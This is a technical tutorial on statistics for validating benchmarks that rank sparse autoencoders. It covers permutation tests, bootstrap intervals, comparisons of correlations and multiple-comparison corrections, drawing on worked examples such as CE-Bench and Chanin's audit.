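*RehearsalBench* is a good example to follow. Before running its benchmark, the team set five criteria for agreement between the two rankings of its AI models. They included a rho of at least 0.6, a bootstrap interval above zero, and a rho of at least 0.4 after leaving out any one model or any one source of real cases. The paper marks a sixth criterion as a later addition and discloses that the team finalized the set of real cases after the benchmark results were in.

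Once the scores exist, the researcher averages them over seeds before ranking, which reduces attenuation. The report should give $n$, rho, an interval, the rho for each seed and a scatter plot. The harder choice is how to calculate the uncertainty, because each method covers different sources of noise:

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | Which score goes with which SAE | The SAEs, tasks and seeds |
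| Bootstrap over SAEs | The SAEs | The tasks and seeds |
| Bootstrap over architectures | The architectures, each with all its SAEs | The tasks and seeds |
| Two-level bootstrap | The SAEs, and the tasks or seeds | The list of architectures |
| Leaving out one SAE or architecture | One member or group at a time | Everything else |

### Permutation tests

Counting orders, as described earlier, is a permutation test. It shuffles the benchmark scores among the SAEs, and the p-value is the share of orders whose rho is at least as far from zero as the observed rho.

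A computer can go through every order of about ten SAEs. For larger panels, it draws random orders. If $b$ of $B$ random orders are at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$. The added 1s count the real order as one of the possibilities, so the p-value can never be zero.

The permutation test gives no interval, and a small p-value shows only that score and quality are related in some way. Two variables can have a rho of zero and still depend on each other, as Yu and Hutson (2020) point out in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*. For example, scores might spread out as quality rises without any upward trend. The usual tests can then give the wrong rate of false positives. To correct this, Yu and Hutson divide rho by an estimate of its standard error, both in the real data and in every shuffle, and compare these ratios.

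Shuffling all 35 scores also ignores the structure of the panel. A simple fix is to shuffle scores only among SAEs with the same L0. Any association due to L0 alone then remains in every shuffle, so the p-value reflects only association beyond that due to L0. Shuffling within each architecture controls for differences between architectures in the same way.

### Bootstrapping the SAEs

The bootstrap uses the panel as a stand-in for the population. The researcher draws $n$ SAEs from the panel at random with replacement, so some SAEs appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then has to compute rho for this resample with the formula that handles ties, because copies of the same SAE tie. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the rho values form the interval.

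Bootstrapping works tolerably with 35 SAEs and badly with five. Five SAEs allow only 126 distinct resamples, ignoring order. Only one contains all five, and it comes up in 3.8% of draws. In 9.6% of draws, the resample contains only two different SAEs, so rho is either +1 or −1. In 0.16%, it contains copies of a single SAE, so rho is undefined.

Enumerating all 3,125 possible resamples of five SAEs gives the exact bootstrap interval. On one of Chanin's variants, SCR swapped one pair of neighbours in its ranking of five SAEs, for a rho of +0.90. The swap affects a resample only if both SAEs are in it, so rho is exactly 1 in 58% of the valid resamples. The 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 1.00, which excludes zero even though the exact permutation test gives a p-value of 0.083. If SCR had ranked all five correctly, rho would be 1 in every valid resample and the interval would have zero width.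 Reporting a bootstrap interval from five SAEs is therefore worse than reporting none, because it makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

### Resampling tasks as well

The bootstrap over SAEs keeps the test tasks fixed. In a two-level bootstrap, each repetition draws SAEs and then tasks, both with replacement. All SAEs on the panel are evaluated on the same tasks, so each repetition must use one draw of tasks for all of them. Training or evaluation seeds belong to a single SAE or recipe, so the researcher draws them separately within each.

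Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods*, compared these options on automatic metrics for text summaries. They split the summarization systems and the input documents into random halves. From one half they computed a 95% interval for the Pearson correlation between a metric and human ratings, then checked whether the interval contained the correlation from the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times on each of three datasets.

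| Method | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Resampling inputs only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resampling systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resampling both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend resampling both systems and inputs, since the coverage of those intervals came closest to 95%. But they measured coverage against the correlation in the second half of the data, which is also noisy, so even a perfect 95% interval for the population's correlation would contain the second half's correlation only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling systems alone gave intervals of nearly the right width, and resampling both gave intervals that were too wide. Resampling only inputs gave intervals that were clearly too narrow by either standard, which confirms that most of the noise came from the choice of systems.

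The observed scores already contain noise from the choice of tasks, and redrawing the tasks adds more, so rhos from the resamples tend to fall below the observed one. *RehearsalBench* reports an interval of 0.50 to 0.92 from redrawing the real cases, and the upper limit equals the observed rho. *RehearsalBench* attributes this to the rho being close to its maximum, but the added noise probably contributes.

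Even the cautious intervals are informative. With 16 systems, about as many as the SAEs on Chanin's sub-panel, the interval for Kendall's tau between the widely used metric ROUGE-2 and human ratings was −0.09 to 0.84. According to Deutsch and colleagues, this means that ROUGE-2 puts between 9% and 54% of system pairs in the wrong order.

Resampling has to match how the data were sampled. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares rankings of nine translation systems under different rating conditions. It resamples the 23 source documents rather than individual segments, because segments from the same document are not independent. For one pair of conditions, the interval for tau is 0.54 to 0.91, and 22.5% of the resamples fall below the paper's threshold for moderate agreement. The nine systems stay fixed, so the interval does not include uncertainty from the choice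 of systems. SAEBench's original probing benchmark has the same nested structure, with 35 tasks drawn from five datasets.

### Resampling architectures

SAEs of one architecture resemble each other, so the researcher can resample whole architectures, keeping the seven SAEs of each together. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) shows how much this kind of grouping can widen the interval. Zhang measured twice, in independent sets of reruns, how much each of 172 decisions by an AI agent had changed the agent's chance of success. The decisions came from 43 attempts at tasks in a text game. Spearman's coefficient between the two sets of measurements was 0.33. Resampling whole attempts gave an interval of 0.13 to 0.52, whereas the standard formula, which treats the 172 decisions as independent, gives 0.19 to 0.46.

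Zhang had 43 groups to resample, but Chanin's panel has only five architectures, which again allow only 126 distinct resamples. The bootstrap also underestimates variance when there are few units. For a mean over $m$ units, its variance estimate is on average $(m-1)/m$ of the true value, which is four-fifths for five architectures and two-thirds for three seeds. An interval from five architectures is therefore a rough lower bound on the uncertainty. For the same reason, it is better to resample Chanin's 32 SCR tasks than the three task-generation seeds they come from.

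With so few groups, it is often clearer to leave out one architecture at a time and report all five values of rho. If rho falls from 0.65 to 0.20 without the standard SAEs, the benchmark mostly separates standard SAEs from the others. Leaving out one SAE at a time identifies any that strongly affect rho, such as one badly misplaced SAE in an otherwise perfect ranking. The range of these values is not a confidence interval. In *RehearsalBench*, rho never fell below 0.90 when any one of the 12 models was left out, but 12 other models might not give a similar value.

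### CE-Bench as a worked case

*CE-Bench* scores SAEs without a language model as judge. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of short stories, each pair presenting one subject in two opposite ways. The contrastive score $C$ is the largest difference in any latent's average activation between the two stories. The independence score $I$ is the largest difference between any latent's activation and its average over all the stories. A third version of the benchmark score subtracts the SAE's sparsity, $S$, multiplied by 0.25, a weight chosen by search.

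The paper compares these scores with SAEBench's interpretability scores, which come from a language-model judge and are not ground truth. It reports no confidence intervals, so the intervals below use the Bonett–Wright formula with a sample size of 48 SAEs.

| Score | Pairs in the same order | Rho | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C+I$ | 791 of 1,128 | 0.55 | 0.30 to 0.73 |
| $C+I-S$ | 852 of 1,128 | 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.82 |
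| $C+I-0.25\,S$ | 872 of 1,128 | 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.84 |

All three scores clearly agree with SAEBench to some extent, but we cannot tell from these intervals whether the sparsity term improves the agreement.

### Comparing two correlations on one panel

The first and last intervals in the table overlap between 0.51 and 0.73. It is tempting to conclude that the two correlations do not differ, but that would be a mistake. Two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 times the sum of the two standard errors. A significant difference requires a gap of only 1.96 times the standard error of the difference:

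$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2-2c\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}$$

Here $c$ is the correlation between the two estimation errors. It is usually positive when both Spearman correlations use the same SAEs and reference, because an unusual SAE tends to shift both estimates in the same direction. If both standard errors are 0.1 and $c$ is 0.7, a gap of 0.16 is significant, even though the intervals overlap for any gap below 0.39.

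Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), a paper on *cocor*, free software for comparing correlations, gives an example using a fictional dataset of 291 people. An intelligence score has a correlation of 0.10 with general knowledge and 0.32 with logic. The separate confidence intervals, calculated for this report, are −0.01 to 0.22 and 0.21 to 0.42. They overlap slightly, yet the p-value for the difference between the correlations is 0.006.

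Overlapping intervals are not evidence of equality either. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) tests whether an AI judge agrees with human raters as well as they agree with one another, and treats overlapping intervals on seven of eight dimensions as a sign of parity. The paper documents its bootstrap in full, including the random seed, but it does not give an interval for the difference, which would have shown how far the judge's agreement with the raters could fall below their agreement with one another.

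A related mistake is to conclude that two correlations differ because one is significant and the other is not. Diedenhofen and Musch call this a fallacy. In Chanin's audit, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC is −0.64 at $N=500$, which is significant, and −0.31 at $N=50$, which is not. Those two results alone do not show that SCR is worse at $N=500$.

The paired bootstrap directly tests the difference between two correlations. In each repetition, the researcher resamples the SAEs once, computes both correlations on that resample, and records the difference. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. Because both correlations come from the same resample, the interval accounts for the errors they share.

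Williams' test needs only three correlations and the panel size. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the two scores' correlations with the reference, $r_{12}$ their correlation with each other, and $\bar r$ the mean of $r_1$ and $r_2$. Then

$$t=(r_1-r_2)\sqrt{\frac{(n-3)(1+r_{12})}{2R+\bar r^2\,\frac{n-3}{n-1}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

with $R=1-r_1^2-r_2^2-r_{12}^2+2r_1r_2r_{12}$ and $n-3$ degrees of freedom. Steiger's test is similar but compares the correlations after Fisher's transformation.

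*CE-Bench* does not give $r_{12}$, the correlation between the scores with and without the sparsity term. The result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed $r_{12}$ | Williams' $t$ | p-value, Williams | p-value, Steiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.7 | 1.89 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| 0.8 | 2.31 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| 0.9 | 3.41 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The improvement from 0.55 to 0.71 is significant if $r_{12}$ is above about 0.74. Anyone with the 48 pairs of scores can easily compute $r_{12}$, and papers that compare two benchmark scores should report it.

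These p-values are approximate, because both tests assume jointly normal data and Pearson's coefficient. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, simulated ten tests of this kind with samples of 20 to 200. Five gave the wrong rate of false positives even with normal data, and none of the other five was robust to every departure from normality in the study. García-Pérez also found 27 psychology papers from 2023 that used the *cocor* software for such comparisons, and ten of them did not name the test.

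Tests for a difference between two correlations also have low power on small panels. Deutsch and colleagues deliberately weakened a summarization metric by giving it only part of each summary. With 16 systems, both Williams' test and the paired bootstrap almost never detected the difference in system-level correlation between the original and weakened versions. Williams' test also loses much of its power as the correlations fall. In one set of 231 comparisons between translation metrics, it found 81 significant differences, but only three after Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations down from an average of 0.9 to 0.6.

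A permutation test did better. It puts both metrics on a common scale, swaps their scores for each summary with probability one half, and recomputes the gap between the correlations. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a larger gap than the observed one. The test would suit a comparison of two versions of one SAE benchmark, since both score every SAE on every task. It would not work for comparing probing with SCR, because their tasks differ.

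The choice of what to swap limits which conclusions the test can support. Gao and colleagues swapped scores by input for 31 translation metrics on 14 systems and found that Spearman's coefficient differed significantly in 284 of the 465 pairs of metrics. These results apply to those 14 systems and may not hold for others.

### Tuning and reporting on the same SAEs

*CE-Bench* chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on the 48 SAEs, and then reported the agreement on those same SAEs. This biases the reported rho upwards, because each candidate weight's measured rho is its true value plus some chance error, and picking the highest favours weights whose error happened to be positive on this panel.

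The size of the bias depends on how many candidate weights there are and how correlated their errors are. Suppose ten weights are equally good in the population, with a true rho near 0.7. If their errors on a panel of 48 have a correlation of 0.8, the highest observed rho will be about 0.06 too high on average. If the correlation is 0.95, the bias is about 0.03. Neighbouring weights give nearly the same ranking, so tuning the weight probably added only a few hundredths to *CE-Bench*'s result. The untuned weight of 1 already gave 0.68.

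The paper also used the same panel to make other choices. It compared three ways of combining the latents' values into one score, with rhos of 0.71, 0.58 and 0.19, and kept the best. The idea of subtracting sparsity came partly from early results in which sparser and less sparse SAEs differed in interpretability. The Williams and Steiger tests do not correct for these choices, so their p-values for the tuned score are too small.

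The sparsity term also makes the result harder to interpret. If SAEBench's scores depend on sparsity, subtracting sparsity from any other score could raise that score's correlation with SAEBench, even if the stories contribute nothing. The paper should have reported the rho of sparsity alone as a baseline.

Splitting the panel would remove the tuning bias, but at a high price. With 24 SAEs for tuning and 24 for reporting, a rho of 0.70 would have an interval of 0.37 to 0.87. Another option is to estimate the bias by bootstrap:

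1. Draw 48 SAEs with replacement and repeat the entire search on them, including the choice of how to combine latents.
2. Compute the winner's rho on the drawn SAEs and on the original panel.
3. Repeat many times, and subtract the average difference from the published rho.

The best solution is to use new SAEs. *CE-Bench* has a second set of 45 SAEs that had no public SAEBench interpretability scores. Chanin paid about $30 to run autointerp five times on each of four SAEs, so scoring all 45 once would cost roughly $70.

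### Counting the correlations

The main table in Chanin's audit contains 48 correlations. If every benchmark were useless, two or three of these correlations would still be significant at the 5% level on average. A benchmark also has two chances to succeed, because it only has to track either GT-MCC or GT-F1. If these two measures were unrelated and a rho of 0.3 counted as success, a useless benchmark would succeed 8% of the time with 35 SAEs, 26% with 15, and 57% with five. The measures are in fact related, so the actual rates are somewhat lower.

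A permutation test can correct for having two chances at a high rho. In each shuffle, the researcher randomly reassigns the benchmark scores among the SAEs, keeping each SAE's GT-MCC and GT-F1 together, and records the larger of the two rhos. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which this value is at least as high as it is in the real data.

Researchers who test many correlations at once can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results they call significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and counts the first $k$ results as significant. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which Deutsch and colleagues use, limits the chance of even one false positive by counting a result as significant only if its p-value is below $0.05/m$.

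Sixteen of Chanin's correlations use the canonical settings, all 35 trained SAEs and three seeds. Approximate p-values, calculated here as if the SAEs were independent, give these counts:

| Rule | Significant, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 11 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, adjusted for any dependence | 8 |
| Bonferroni | 7 |

The standard procedure is reliable for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. These 16 tests share one panel and their correlations have mixed signs, so the adjusted version, which divides the thresholds by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{16}$ (about 3.4), is safer. The strongest results, including the correlations of probing for in-sae combinations (+0.87) and SCR at $N=10$ (+0.65) with GT-MCC, remain significant under every rule. So does TPP's correlation of −0.69 with GT-F1, but its negative sign means that TPP tends to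 fall as GT-F1 rises.

Chanin's small variant panels give nine correlations over five trained SAEs. Two of them are perfect, with a p-value of 0.017 each. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the second-smallest of nine p-values is 0.011, so none of the nine is significant after correction. With five SAEs, even a perfect correlation cannot stay significant under a Bonferroni correction for more than three tests.

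A correction for multiple comparisons only works if the researcher counts every correlation tested, including those from settings left out of the paper. Correlations that serve as checks, such as those on the negative controls, can form a separate group if the researcher decides this in advance.

### Two model paragraphs

For a panel of 35, a results paragraph might read as follows. All the numbers are invented.

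> We tested whether the benchmark ranks SAEs by GT-MCC. The panel represents SAEs of five architectures with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 15 to 45, trained on SynthSAEBench-16k. We chose the panel, k = 16 and GT-MCC before scoring any SAE. With scores averaged over three task-generation seeds, ρ was 0.66 (n = 35); the individual seeds gave 0.58, 0.61 and 0.64. The 95% interval was 0.38 to 0.83 when we resampled SAEs, and 0.31 to 0.81 when we resampled SAEs and tasks. Resampling the five architectures gave a rough interval of 0.22 to 0.84. Leaving out one architecture at a time gave values of ρ from 0.41 (without standard SAEs) to 0.74. We computed six correlations, all listed in the appendix, and controlled the false discovery rate at 5%. We excluded the oracle and the three broken controls from ρ; the benchmark ranked the oracle first and the controls last. The scatter plot shows every SAE,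 coloured by architecture.

With five SAEs, most of those calculations would be meaningless, and there is room to show the data instead:

> We trained five SAEs on the variant with more frequent firing. In order of GT-MCC, they were A (0.78), B (0.77), C (0.74), D (0.70) and E (0.61). The benchmark ranked them C, D, A, E, B. It placed C first under all three task-generation seeds, and the gap between C and B was four times the seed noise. Spearman's ρ was −0.10 (exact two-sided p = 0.95), but five SAEs are too few to distinguish a useless benchmark from a good one, so we draw no conclusion about other SAEs.

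The ranks are more useful here because ten of the 120 possible orders have a rho of −0.10, and they involve quite different mistakes. The benchmark put the second-best SAE last and two middling ones at the top. Another order with the same rho puts the best SAE last and ranks the other four almost correctly, which would suggest looking for something unusual about that SAE.
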